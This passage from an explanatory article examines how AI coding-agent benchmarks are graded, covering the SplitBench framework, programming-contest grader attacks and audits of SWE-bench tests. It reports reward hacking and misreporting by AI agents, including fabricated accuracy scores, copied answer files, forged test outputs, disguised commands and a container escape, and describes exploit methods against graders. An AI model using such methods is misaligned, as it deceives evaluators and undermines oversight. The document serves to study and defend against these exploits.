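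The earlier exploits fail for the same reason. A conftest.py hook that turns failures into passes changes a report that the Oracle doesn't use. A function that ends the process early leaves the Oracle without a value, which counts as a failure. An object whose equality check always returns true has to be converted to ordinary text before it leaves the test environment, and the comparison happens elsewhere. To pass, the submission has to return "ace" for an expression it receives only during grading, and the simplest way to do that is usually to implement the feature.

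The strength of this protection depends on how hard the outputs are to predict. Suppose a test consisted of ten yes-or-no questions whose answers the submission did not know. It could guess them all with a probability of

1 ÷ 2¹⁰ = 1 ÷ 1,024.

With a single question, it would pass half the time. If the answer followed from the task description, it would not have to guess.

For tests that use random inputs, the Oracle generates the inputs from a seed that the evaluator chooses for each run and keeps secret, so an agent that has read the grading code still can't predict them. OpenAI's ExploitGym run lacked this protection.

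A forged reply can also target the Oracle. In an early version of one converted task, the Oracle reserved memory according to a number in the reply, so a huge number could have used up all the memory on the host. The Oracle now runs in its own process with limits on time and memory. If a reply makes it crash, the submission fails the test.

### Tests that interfere with each other

Moving the answers does not stop one test from affecting the next. In polyglot-c-py, the Terminal-Bench task that combines Python and C, the Python side can replace the compiled C program during grading. Houlamy and colleagues found that a program whose C side prints nothing can pass this way.

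SplitBench runs each test in its own environment and deletes that environment afterwards, so the Python side and the C side never share one. Rebuilding the submission for every test would be slow, so SplitBench builds it once, saves the result and starts each environment from a copy. The build step receives no test inputs, so it can't prepare an answer for a particular test.

SplitBench keeps together the tests that the original benchmark runs together. The 12 ABS tests, for example, run in four groups, and tests in the same group share an environment. This grouping makes the converted task behave like the original, but tests in the same group can still interfere with each other.

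Runs can also affect each other through the network. An agent in SplitBench has no direct connection to the internet. A proxy lets it reach only the sites that the task allows, and a separate relay carries its requests to the model provider. The relay keeps the access key. By default, it forwards only requests for the model's output, because the provider may also offer file storage, where one run could leave notes for another, or a web search that would bypass the proxy.

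An agent could still misuse a site that the task allows, as OpenAI's agents misused their package repository. Houlamy and colleagues say that checking individual requests would reduce this risk, but the proxy would then have to read encrypted traffic.

### An old rule from programming contests

Programming contest organisers faced the same problem long before coding agents existed, because they also run code written by people who want a high score. Martin Mareš, who organises Czech programming contests, surveyed attacks on contest graders in *Security of Grading Systems*, published in the International Olympiad in Informatics' journal, *Olympiads in Informatics* (2021).

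Since 2010, the Olympiad has combined each contestant's code with a small grader in a single program. In Mareš's example, the grader picks a secret number between 0 and a million, and the contestant's code must find it with at most 20 questions of the form "Is it less than x?". Twenty questions are just enough, since each answer can halve the range and 2²⁰ is slightly more than a million.

The grader counts the questions, but the contestant's code can get around the count by copying the whole running program, asking a question in the copy and passing the answer back, so the counter in the original never changes. The Olympiad's graders used cryptic names and a secret string in the output to make cheating harder, but some contestants still managed to cheat.

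Mareš concludes that no reliable security boundary is possible inside one process. He recommends checking the answers outside the sandbox, after the contestant's program has stopped, with only a narrow channel between the two. SplitBench follows this advice closely. It also lets anyone read the adapter and the Oracle's code, because its design doesn't depend on hiding how the grader works.

The survey describes two further leaks that matter for coding agents. In one, a source file can make the compiler copy another file into the finished program, so a submission can read anything the compiler can read. SplitBench builds submissions in an environment without the expected answers, so this trick would not reveal them.

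The other leak is through feedback. If a contest reports how much time and memory a program used on each test, the program can encode information about the secret test data in the amounts it uses. Mareš estimates that a contestant could learn 13 bits per test this way, 8 from memory use and 5 from running time. That is enough to reveal the size of an input, though not its contents. SplitBench reports results only to the evaluator.

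But a contest submission is usually one program, while a coding agent may change files all over a machine. SplitBench must therefore also collect the agent's changes and copy them onto a clean image.

### Other graders that check the outputs themselves

Houlamy and colleagues describe SplitBench as the first framework in the scientific literature for evaluating coding agents that separates running the tests from judging the results. However, they also discuss MirrorCode, a 2026 benchmark in which agents rebuild a program from its behaviour. MirrorCode compares the outputs outside the containers that run the agent's code. MirrorCode handles only this kind of task, so the newer part of SplitBench is that it can use the tests of existing benchmarks.

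In another benchmark, the grader calculates the correct results from data the agent never sees. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) describes a task in which the agent trains a model and reports its accuracy. A simple script checked only that the submission included a model file and a report with the right fields. DeepSeek-R1-Zero made up plausible scores and submitted an empty model file. The submission passed the script, but recalculating the scores on the hidden data exposed it.

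In another task, the agent had to find certain entries in a large log. OpenAI's o3 came across a folder with the precomputed answers and copied them. This took two steps, while an honest solution takes about eight. When Thaman removed the folder, o3 solved the task honestly.

Thaman tested 13 models with and without four protective measures:

| Protection | Runs with an exploit |
|---|---|
| None | 6.5% |
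| Random file names or markers | 5.2% |
| Checks on each intermediate step | 4.4% |
| No access to unnecessary files | 4.1% |
| Grader outside the sandbox, strict formats, protected files | 3.8% |
| All four | 0.8% |

The agents solved about as many tasks with all four measures as with none (82.8% compared with 83.2%). The most effective single measure, which included moving the grader, removed less than half of the exploits.

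These numbers are weak evidence about the effect of separation alone. Thaman writes that a grader outside the sandbox computed success in all runs, so it is unclear what moving the grader added. The exploit rate comes from the record of each agent's actions and includes attempts that gained nothing. The models date from 2024 and 2025, and a newer model might find ways around protections that stopped these.

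### Converting Terminal-Bench and DeepSWE

Moving a task to SplitBench requires rewriting its tests so that one part runs the code and another checks the results. Houlamy and colleagues gave this work to Claude Opus 5.5. One agent wrote each conversion, and a second agent reviewed it, looking for ways to break it. The reviewer asked for changes to 173 of the 180 finished conversions and found at least one security problem in 67 of them.

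The median conversion took just under two hours and would have cost about $10 at Anthropic's public prices. All 180 would have cost about $3,000, or nearly $17 each on average, so some tasks cost much more than the median. These figures exclude the coordinating agents and the later revisions made when the rules changed.

The 180 conversions cover 68 of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0 and 112 of the 113 in DeepSWE. The other 22 tasks failed for these reasons:

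| Reason for exclusion | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Needs special privileges or system files | 5 |
| Sets a speed target | 4 |
| Converted task too large | 4 |
| Result is a running process | 3 |
| Result is outside any folder SplitBench could collect | 2 |
| Reference solution fails the original tests | 2 |
| Needs more than the researchers' machine could provide | 1 |
| Claude's safeguards stopped the conversion | 1 |

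Speed targets are hard to check because the submission controls everything in the test environment, including any clock. But contest graders time untrusted programs, and Mareš puts the usual random error at no more than a few tens of milliseconds. A later version of SplitBench might therefore be able to time slow programs from outside, though it would also have to prevent tricks such as storing earlier outputs.

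### Does the converted grader give the same verdicts?

Houlamy and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT 6.1 Sol attempt every converted task twice under the original grader and twice under SplitBench. They then graded a copy of each attempt's files with the other grader. They left out five tasks whose original tests check something a copy of the files doesn't preserve, such as a running server.

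The two graders agreed on 1,356 of 1,374 comparisons, or 98.7%. In five of the 18 disagreements, the original grader was wrong because it counted crashed tests as passed. In another 12, the agent had changed the existing tests or added tests that did not compile. The original grader ran those files, while SplitBench used the benchmark's own tests. The last disagreement came from a program whose result depended on timing.

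The 98.7% leaves out seven attempts by GPT 6.1 Sol that SplitBench refused to grade. They contained symbolic links, which are files that point to other files, and two conversions wrongly rejected them. Even if all seven counted as disagreements, the rate would be

1,356 ÷ 1,381 ≈ 98.2%.

Over both runs, Sonnet passed 241 tasks under the original graders and 243 under SplitBench, while GPT passed 284 under the original graders and 274 under SplitBench. GPT's small drop may be due to chance, since the agent started each attempt from scratch, or to the rejected links and SplitBench's tighter network limits. Either way, SplitBench appears to grade ordinary work much as the original benchmarks do.

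To test whether the graders could resist cheating, which agreement on ordinary work does not show, the agent that wrote each conversion also prepared attacks on the task's grading. The original graders accepted 230 of the 429 attacks, and SplitBench accepted none. One of the 230, on a task to fix a security flaw, deleted the file that contained the flaw.

Houlamy and colleagues kept a conversion only if it rejected every attack prepared for it, so the zero is weaker evidence than it looks. The 230 attacks that the original graders accepted are better evidence, because they show how easily those graders could be fooled. They don't show how SplitBench would do against an attacker that had not helped to build it.

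### Agents told to cheat

Houlamy and colleagues therefore told separate Claude Opus 5.5 agents to get a passing result without solving the task, and gave each agent one attempt. For every task, one agent had only a description of SplitBench and another could also read the adapter and the Oracle's code, but neither had the expected answers.

| Outcome | Description only | With grading code |
|---|---|---|
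| Stopped by Claude's safeguards | 41 | 12 |
| Rejected by SplitBench | 117 | 126 |
| Passed through weak tests | 14 | 33 |
| Passed with public answers | 7 | 5 |
| Passed with a faked implementation | 0 | 3 |
| Passed through a conversion error | 1 | 1 |
| Passed through a flaw in SplitBench | 0 | 0 |
| All attempts | 180 | 180 |

The safeguards kept 53 of the 360 attempts from finishing, and 64 of the remaining 307 passed. With the grading code, SplitBench rejected 126 of 168 finished attempts (75%).

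In 47 of the 64 passes, the agent exploited a test that would accept poor work in any environment. One task was to count the tokens, the small pieces of text that language models process, in a dataset. The test only checked that the right number appeared somewhere in the answer file, and one agent submitted a file containing every number below ten million. In the polyglot-c-py task, where SplitBench had closed the route between the two languages, an agent passed with a table of answers to the three fixed inputs. When the researchers ran these 47 submissions through the original graders, 40 also passed.

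These weak tests were far more common in Terminal-Bench, where agents exploited them in 29 of the 68 converted tasks, compared with five of the 112 from DeepSWE. The overall rejection rate was 75%, but it differed greatly between the two benchmarks. From the list of affected tasks, we can infer that agents with the grading code passed at least 30 of the 68 Terminal-Bench tasks (44%) and at most 12 of the 112 DeepSWE tasks (11%).

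This also affects the comparison with the Terminal-Bench tests that Zeng and colleagues repaired, where Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 63.1% of attempts when it had the grading code. SplitBench's overall figure is much lower, at 25%, but on Terminal-Bench alone the gap is at most 19 points. The tasks and the attacking models also differed, and Opus 5 could read any expected answers in the test code. Keeping the answers secret probably helps, but we can't tell from these two studies by how much.

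Another 12 passes relied on answers that were already public. Both benchmarks have published their tests, so an agent can remember the expected values or find them online. SplitBench calls these values hidden, but it can hide them only from the submitted code while that code runs. Preventing such passes requires test inputs that nobody has published.

The two conversion errors were simple. One conversion was supposed to grade a package server but never checked the server the agent had set up. In the chess task, a comment in the Oracle's code gave the expected answer. The reviewing agent had approved both conversions, although Houlamy and colleagues say a careful human reader would have noticed the errors.

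### Correct outputs without the requested code

The three faked implementations are the most interesting passes because they cast doubt on the claim that a submission "cannot forge a pass" even if it takes over the test environment.

In the first, the agent had to add new statistics to the Python library narwhals. Its submission handed the calculations to pandas, which already offers them. In the second, the agent had to make a library reject certain inputs that contained a line break. It replaced a function in the adapter with one that looked for line breaks and reported a rejection, and left the library unchanged.

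The third submission prevented the tests from running and wrote the whole reply itself. The task was to add a feature to a Go networking library. The agent could work out the expected results, such as an error or a blocked call, from the task and the Oracle's code, so it didn't need the hidden data.

Houlamy and colleagues don't count these as flaws in SplitBench, because the Oracle received the outputs it was supposed to require. That division of responsibility is reasonable, but the third submission did forge its results, so the claim is true only when the submission can't work out the right outputs without doing the task. Tests with many varied inputs would make forgery harder.

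The original graders rejected all three, but only because the agents had written their exploits for SplitBench's adapter. The same kind of exploit would be easier in the original test program, where the code could report a pass without producing a correct value.

Even varied tests can't show how a submission produced its outputs. Programming contests have the same problem. Some give Python programs more time than C++ programs because Python runs slowly. Mareš shows how a contestant can get the extra time by hiding a compiled C++ program inside a Python file, and he considers the known defences incomplete. On a Terminal-Bench task to translate an old COBOL program into Python, one agent submitted a Python program that compiled and ran the COBOL instead of translating it.

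SplitBench keeps the agent's trajectory and submission for anyone who wants to check the method, but these records don't affect the verdict. Houlamy and colleagues want a person to judge the method, because an agent writes much of its own trajectory and could mislead an automatic reviewer. This seems wise, since OpenAI's agents had learned to disguise their commands.

### What the attack study did not test

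No attack got through SplitBench itself, but this result covers only part of the framework. Houlamy and colleagues told the agents not to escape from the container, gain extra privileges, or attack the proxy, the relay or the host. They added these limits because Claude's safeguards otherwise stopped the attempts. They reviewed the code for the proxy, the relay and the container settings separately, but the agents never tested it.

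SplitBench uses Docker and keeps the Oracle and the expected answers on the host, so an agent that escaped its container could read or change them. OpenAI's agents have escaped a container through a known kernel flaw. Houlamy and colleagues assume that agents cannot escape the container, but say virtual machines could replace it without changing the rest of the design.

In *Measuring Security Without Fooling Ourselves*, a position paper on testing security agents, Abdelnabi, Hicks and colleagues (2026) illustrate this risk with an invented benchmark that, like SplitBench, keeps the answers on the host. The agent finds that its container can control the host's container software, starts a more powerful container and reads the answers from the disk. They call for separating the agent's privileges from the answers, but warn that sandboxes can fail and need constant testing.

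They suggest planting canaries, which are secret random values that an honest agent has no reason to read. If a canary turns up in an agent's work, the agent has accessed something it shouldn't have. This would be a useful addition to SplitBench, because the Oracle could not distinguish an honest answer from one stolen from the host.

For 87 of the 112 DeepSWE tasks, SplitBench also makes an exception to its rule. These tasks have regression tests, sometimes thousands, that check whether older features still work. Rewriting them all would have taken a lot of work, so SplitBench accepts the passes and failures that the original test runner reports from the test environment. It still checks the requested feature by its outputs. A submission could therefore add the feature correctly, break something else and forge the regression results to hide the damage.

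The evidence also comes entirely from the people who built SplitBench. They plan to release the software and the converted tasks when the paper is published, so outsiders could not yet repeat the tests when the preprint appeared. The same model, Claude Opus 5.5, wrote the conversions, reviewed them and attacked them. It may overlook the same weaknesses when attacking a conversion that it overlooked when writing it.

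A smaller study compared the graders on attacks aimed at the original benchmarks. Claude's safeguards intervened in 264 of 360 attempts. Of the other 96 attempts, 71 succeeded against the original grader, and SplitBench rejected 55 of those 71 submissions. The comparison is direct because both graders received the same files, but it favours SplitBench because the agents had not designed these attacks to work against it.

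Letting several attacking models keep trying would be a much stronger test than giving each agent one attempt with the container off limits. Abdelnabi and colleagues propose setting a budget, for example treating an environment as effectively secure if an agent can't break it after spending $10,000. They don't present this as a guarantee, but it would show readers how hard someone had tried to break the environment.

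## Tests that accept wrong fixes and reject right ones

SplitBench kept the expected answers secret, but on 34 of its 180 tasks agents passed anyway because the tests accepted poor work. An agent that is honestly trying to solve a task can also misunderstand the bug, submit a faulty fix and pass. Or it may submit a correct fix and fail because a test requires something that isn't in the task description. A sandbox prevents neither error, because the submission hasn't interfered with anything.

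### Tests written for a single change

A maintainer who adds tests to a pull request has usually already seen the fix. The tests only need to show that this change works and to fail if someone later breaks it. A benchmark uses the same tests to separate every correct solution from every incorrect one, which is much harder.

In *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* (2026), OpenAI gives this as a reason such tests are often too strict. It adds that maintainers and contributors may settle the details in long discussions, so the issue, the merged code and the tests do not always match.

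The invented page-counting library can show both kinds of error. Suppose users can choose how many entries go on a page, but all three hidden tests use ten. A patch that adds nine to the number of entries before dividing by the page size passes every test. But with 20 entries to a page, a list of 25 needs two pages, and the patched function divides 34 by 20, rounds down and returns 1. The last five entries are missing again, so the verdict is a false pass.

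Now suppose the maintainer moved the calculation into a new function called count_pages, and the new test calls that function by name. An agent that corrects the division in the existing code has fixed the bug for every user, but the test stops with an error and wrongly fails the agent because its code has no count_pages function.

### OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified

*Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, February 2026) reports a search for false fails. It covered the 138 tasks (27.6% of the benchmark) that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task, and another team checked any fault they reported. OpenAI found that at least 82 of the 138 tasks (59.4%) had serious faults that could make correct work fail.

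In 49 of these tasks, the tests required a particular implementation. One task is to change pylint, a tool that checks Python code, so that its diagrams include type information. The tests import a function called get_annotation, which the reference fix introduced but the task description never mentions. A patch that solves the problem without a function of that name fails. Jimenez and colleagues had tried to exclude tasks like this from the original SWE-bench, but this one remained, and OpenAI's reviewers later approved it for SWE-bench Verified.

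In another 26 tasks, the tests checked for features that the description left out. For example, a pull request for SymPy, the algebra library, fixed three bugs in one function, but the task describes only one of them. Models often fixed that bug correctly and then failed the tests for the other two. The remaining seven tasks had other faults.

The 59.4% covers only the 138 tasks that OpenAI audited. OpenAI chose tasks that o3 often failed, so faults of this kind are probably less common in the other 362. The 82 faulty tasks are 16.4% of the benchmark's 500, and the share is higher if any of the unaudited tasks have the same problem.

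Some later accounts also misstate what was wrong with the tests. Clauday's *OpenAI Just Killed SWE-bench Verified*, for example, explains the 59.4% as "correct fixes get rejected and wrong fixes pass", but the figure covers only correct fixes that the tests reject. The audit was poorly suited to finding wrong fixes that pass, because OpenAI left out the tasks that models pass every time, which are the most likely to have tests that accept almost anything.

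A test that is too strict lowers some models' scores more than others. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had considered almost impossible. The tests for one Django task require a parameter called edit_only, which the description does not explicitly ask for. The model's reasoning mentioned that Django had added this parameter around version 4.1. A model that has memorized details of later versions of the project can therefore pass a test that a better programmer without that knowledge would fail.

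### OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Pro

OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as the replacement, but then audited it too and withdrew the recommendation in July 2026. An automated filter used the task descriptions, the tests and earlier attempts by models to flag 286 of the 731 public tasks as possibly broken. Two groups then reviewed those 286.

In one review, agents examined each task several times and could run the tests and read the surrounding code, which often clarifies a vague description. A researcher then made the final decision and counted 200 tasks as broken, or 27.4% of the benchmark. In the other review, five experienced developers examined each task, and the count was 249, or 34.1%. The developers and the agents overlapped on the type of fault in 74% of cases.

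The faults fell into four types: tests that were too strict, descriptions that left out something the tests required, descriptions that pointed to the wrong behaviour, and tests that checked too little. The Decoder gives an example from OpenLibrary, an online book catalogue, where the description specified a single space but the hidden test required two, so an agent that followed the instructions would fail.

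The two reviews differed most on tests that checked too little. The developers chose this as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, and the agents in 4.1%. This fault is harder to notice because the reviewer has to think of a wrong solution that nobody has tested for. Neither review looked at the 445 tasks that the filter had passed, which may contain more faults of every type.

OpenAI had a reason to want SWE-bench Pro discredited, because its Codex agent had done badly on it. With GPT-5.5, Codex scored 31 points on SWE-bench Pro and between 64 and 84 on the other tests in Artificial Analysis's ranking, according to The Decoder. OpenAI also hasn't published which tasks it considers broken, as *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026) complains. But an independent audit of the whole set gives OpenAI some support. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a post on the forum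 LessWrong, judged 15–24% of the tasks unsolvable because they were ambiguous or their tests were too narrow.

These numbers are hard to reconcile with the best scores. The top result on the public tasks had reached 80.3%, or about 587 of the 731. The developers had flagged about 180 tasks in which correct work was likely to fail, excluding the roughly 69 whose main fault was that the tests checked too little. Even an agent that passed all of the other 551 tasks would have to pass at least 36 of those 180 to reach 587.

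Some of those passes may come from lucky guesses or from a close reading of the project's conventions. Others may come from agents that remembered the reference fix or found it in the repository's history. The reference fix has the function names and spacing that the tests require, so an agent that copies it passes even the unfair tests.

### Wrong patches that passed

Finding false passes requires examining patches that the grader has already accepted. In *UTBoost*, the 2025 study that also found faults in SWE-bench's parser, Yu and colleagues had the language model GPT-4o write new tests based on each issue and the project's code. They ran these tests on the reference fix and on agents' patches that had passed the original tests. If a patch and the reference fix gave different results, two of the researchers examined the case by hand.

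One task from seaborn, a charting library, is to make a curve-fitting function handle missing data in either of its two inputs, x and y. The original test removes values from both inputs in the same rows. An agent's patch passed this test by dropping the missing values from each input separately. But when only x has a gap, the two inputs end up with different lengths and the function stops with an error.

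The new tests exposed 36 tasks with insufficient tests across SWE-bench Lite and SWE-bench Verified, 13 of them in both. Of the patches that had passed on the affected tasks, 170 of 599 (28.4%) were wrong in Lite and 92 of 584 (15.7%) in Verified. The study found that SWE-bench had accepted 345 wrong patches in total, including those accepted because of parser errors.

The effect on any one score was small. Amazon's agent, then first on the Verified leaderboard, lost seven passes and fell from 55.0% to 53.6%. Second-place devlo lost three and fell from 54.2%, also to 53.6%. The top scores were so close that these corrections changed 11 of the 45 positions on the leaderboard.

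That study used agents from 2024, and its method probably missed many faults. It finds a weak test only if some agent has submitted a patch that passes the old tests and fails the new one. If GPT-4o wrote no test that caught a wrong patch, the patch still counted as a pass.

### Would the maintainers accept the patch?

In a METR study published in March 2026, four maintainers from three projects in SWE-bench Verified reviewed 296 patches by five models, the newest of which were GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. They decided whether they would merge each patch, without knowing whether a person or a model had written it.

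Maintainers do not always agree with one another, so METR also gave them 47 of the original human fixes, which the projects had merged years before. The maintainers accepted only 68% of these. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%, so a rate of 34%, for example, becomes 50%.

After this adjustment, the maintainers' rates averaged 24.2 percentage points below the benchmark scores, compared with 34.9 points without it. METR concludes that the maintainers would not merge roughly half of the patches that pass the tests.

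The half of passing patches that maintainers rejected were not all false passes. Maintainers rejected some because they did not fix the bug or broke other code, but they rejected others for poor style or for ignoring the project's conventions, and a badly written patch can still solve the task. The agents also had one attempt and no feedback, while a human contributor would normally revise the patch after a review. METR does not claim that the models are incapable of writing acceptable patches.

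METR assumed that the maintainers would reject any patch that failed the tests. To check this, it showed them 31 failing patches for 27 tasks, and found only one task where a valid patch had failed the tests. OpenAI had found at least 82 tasks in the same benchmark with tests or descriptions that could make correct work fail.

The difference is smaller than it seems, because one case in 27 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 19%. The two studies also measured different things. A test that would unfairly reject some correct patches may have been right to reject the patch that failed it. Older models fail mostly because their patches are wrong. As models improve, more of their remaining failures will be on tasks with unfair tests, and METR's assumption will become less safe.

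### Patches that stop the crash

Security benchmarks often use an even simpler check. They run a proof of concept, an input that crashed the unpatched program, and accept the patch if the program no longer crashes. *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks*, an October 2026 study from Northwestern University, measured how often this check accepts patches that fail the developers' own tests.

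The researchers collected 112 security bugs from 84 projects written in C, C++, Go and Rust. They rebuilt each patched program and ran the crashing input ten times, since some crashes happen only occasionally. They then ran the project's existing tests, and finally the tests the developers had added with the real fix.

| Model | Stopped the crash | Passed the older tests | Passed the developers' new tests | Crash-stopping patches that failed the new tests |
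|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 77.7% | 97.3% | 43.8% | 43.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 84.8% | 94.6% | 48.2% | 43.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 90.2% | 94.6% | 60.7% | 32.7% |

A benchmark that checked only for crashes would give Opus 4.7 a nearly perfect score, although a third of the patches it would count as successful failed the developers' tests. Nearly every patch passed the older tests, so they added little.

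A patch can stop a crash and still be wrong, as happened with a possible fix for a bug in the programming language PHP. PHP's range function makes a list of values between two endpoints, and it crashed when one endpoint was a number and the other an empty list. The patch reports an error unless both endpoints are text. It stops the crash and passes the older tests, but it also rejects a number paired with the text "0", which PHP is supposed to accept. The developers' new test checks that combination.

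Showing agents the crash check also raised their scores on it much more than their scores on the developers' tests. For the 62 bugs in Go, the researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4 the short program that triggers the crash. The share of patches that stopped the crash rose from 69.4% to 95.2%, while the share that passed the developers' tests rose only from 41.9% to 48.4%. So most of the extra patches that stopped the crash didn't do what the developers intended.

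However, the developers' tests, like those in SWE-bench, come from a single pull request and may be too strict in the same ways. Yu, Shi and colleagues (2026) note in *Patch Validation in Automated Vulnerability Repair* that such tests can also encode where the root cause is and how best to fix it. A patch that removes the vulnerability another way might fail. The 32.7% therefore probably includes some good patches. The Northwestern researchers accept that some of the tests may be too narrow.

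They also describe a false fail caused by conflicting edits rather than by what a test demanded. An agent fixed a flaw in Fiber, a web framework, and improved an existing test in a file that the developers had also changed. When the harness tried to add the developers' tests, the two sets of edits conflicted and the harness recorded a failure. Such conflicts affected up to about 32% of the cases in one full run. The researchers now restore those test files before adding the new tests.

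### What grader errors do to a score

Datacurve, the start-up behind the DeepSWE benchmark, estimated both kinds of error for SWE-bench Pro and DeepSWE in the same audit that looked for copied fixes. It used a language model to judge whether each patch did what the task required, then compared the model's judgement with the benchmark's grade. The model reviewed 789 attempts on SWE-bench Pro and 735 on DeepSWE, according to the website Noqta.

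| Benchmark | False passes | False fails |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Pro | 8.5% | 24.0% |
| DeepSWE | 0.3% | 1.1% |

It is unclear what these percentages are shares of. VentureBeat writes that SWE-bench Pro accepted wrong implementations 8.5% of the time and rejected correct ones 24% of the time, which suggests that the first rate is a share of all wrong implementations and the second a share of all correct ones. Noqta reads the 8.5% as a share of passes, which would mean that about one in twelve implementations that passed was wrong. Both rates could also be shares of all attempts.

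Suppose an agent's work is really correct on 70% of the tasks. Its measured score would be different under each reading:

| The error rates are shares of | Calculation | Measured score |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong work and correct work | 0.70 × 0.76 + 0.30 × 0.085 | 55.8% |
| All attempts | 0.70 − 0.24 + 0.085 | 54.5% |
| Passes and fails | (0.70 − 0.24) ÷ (1 − 0.085 − 0.24) | 68.1% |

In the first two cases, the benchmark understates the agent's ability by about 15 points. In the third, the errors nearly cancel out because passes far outnumber fails, so the smaller error rate among passes affects almost as many attempts as the larger error rate among fails. Using these rates to correct a published score requires first establishing which reading is right.

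Under the first reading, grader errors also make models look more alike. If t is the true share of correct work, then

measured score = 0.76t + 0.085(1 − t) = 0.085 + 0.675t.

Grader errors of this size would shrink a true 10-point gap between two models to 6.75 points. Noqta reports that the best and worst models were about 30 points apart on SWE-bench Pro and 70 points apart on DeepSWE. The same errors would shrink a 70-point gap to about 47, so they could explain only part of the difference between the two benchmarks. Datacurve says that DeepSWE's reference fixes average 668 lines, compared with 120 for SWE-bench Pro, and longer tasks may separate the models better.

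By the same formula, a perfect agent would score only 76%, below the best published result of 80.3%. If the first reading is right, the error rates must differ between agents. For example, an agent that copies the reference fix gets no false fails.

Datacurve has an interest in these results, since it is comparing its own benchmark with a competitor. The near-zero rates for DeepSWE show that the judge seldom disagreed with a grader at random, so the disagreements on SWE-bench Pro are probably not just noise. But the judge may have accepted too many patches on SWE-bench Pro, where vague descriptions leave more room to call a patch correct. Datacurve's website gives slightly different figures, 8% and 25%.

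### Repairs and the errors they add

Adding tests reduces false passes, and *UTBoost* spent an average of only $1.60 per task generating them. But the new tests check patches against the reference fix, which may behave in ways the issue doesn't require. In the page-counting library, the reference fix might report an error for a negative number of entries, while another correct patch returns zero. A generated test for that input would wrongly reject the second patch. *UTBoost* therefore checked each disagreement by hand. Without that step, the added tests may cause correct patches to fail.

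Human reviewers can catch such tests, but they miss many. Although developers had vetted every task in SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI's later audit found 82 faulty tasks, and *UTBoost* found 26 with insufficient tests. Reviewing the patches instead of the tests is slower, and the result depends on the reviewer, as METR's maintainers showed when they rejected a third of the human fixes that their projects had already merged.

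Removing the faulty tasks can distort the score too, if reviewers look only at tasks that models fail. Suppose an agent passes 400 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified and fails all 82 of the faulty ones. Without those 82, its score rises from 80% to

400 ÷ 418 ≈ 95.7%.

The correction may be fair to the agent, but nobody has checked whether the 400 passes were deserved. Reviewers should also check a random sample of the passes to avoid this bias.

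Another approach is to write new tasks, designing the description and tests together. Epoch AI describes DeepSWE's tests as hand-written and based on observable behaviour, so they should not depend on a function's name. In the page-counting task, such a test would check the number of pages a user sees. The task writers can still forget a case or disagree with a reasonable reading of their own description.

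OpenAI prefers tasks that experts write and keep private, because models can't train on them. But outsiders can't check the tests. Ganhotra points to OpenAI's "Expert-SWE (Internal)", on which the company reported 73.1% for GPT-5.5 without explaining what the benchmark contains or how it was vetted. Only OpenAI could find out whether a third of its tests are as faulty as those in SWE-bench Pro.

Ganhotra wants every published score to come with a record of how reviewers checked the tasks, which hidden requirements the tests assume, and what the developers did about leaks. Developers should report a separate score for any part of the benchmark that is cleaner than the rest. For private benchmarks, an independent reviewer could inspect the tasks and a sample of the graded patches under a confidentiality agreement, then publish how often the tests accept wrong fixes and how often they reject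 right ones, with the denominator for each rate.
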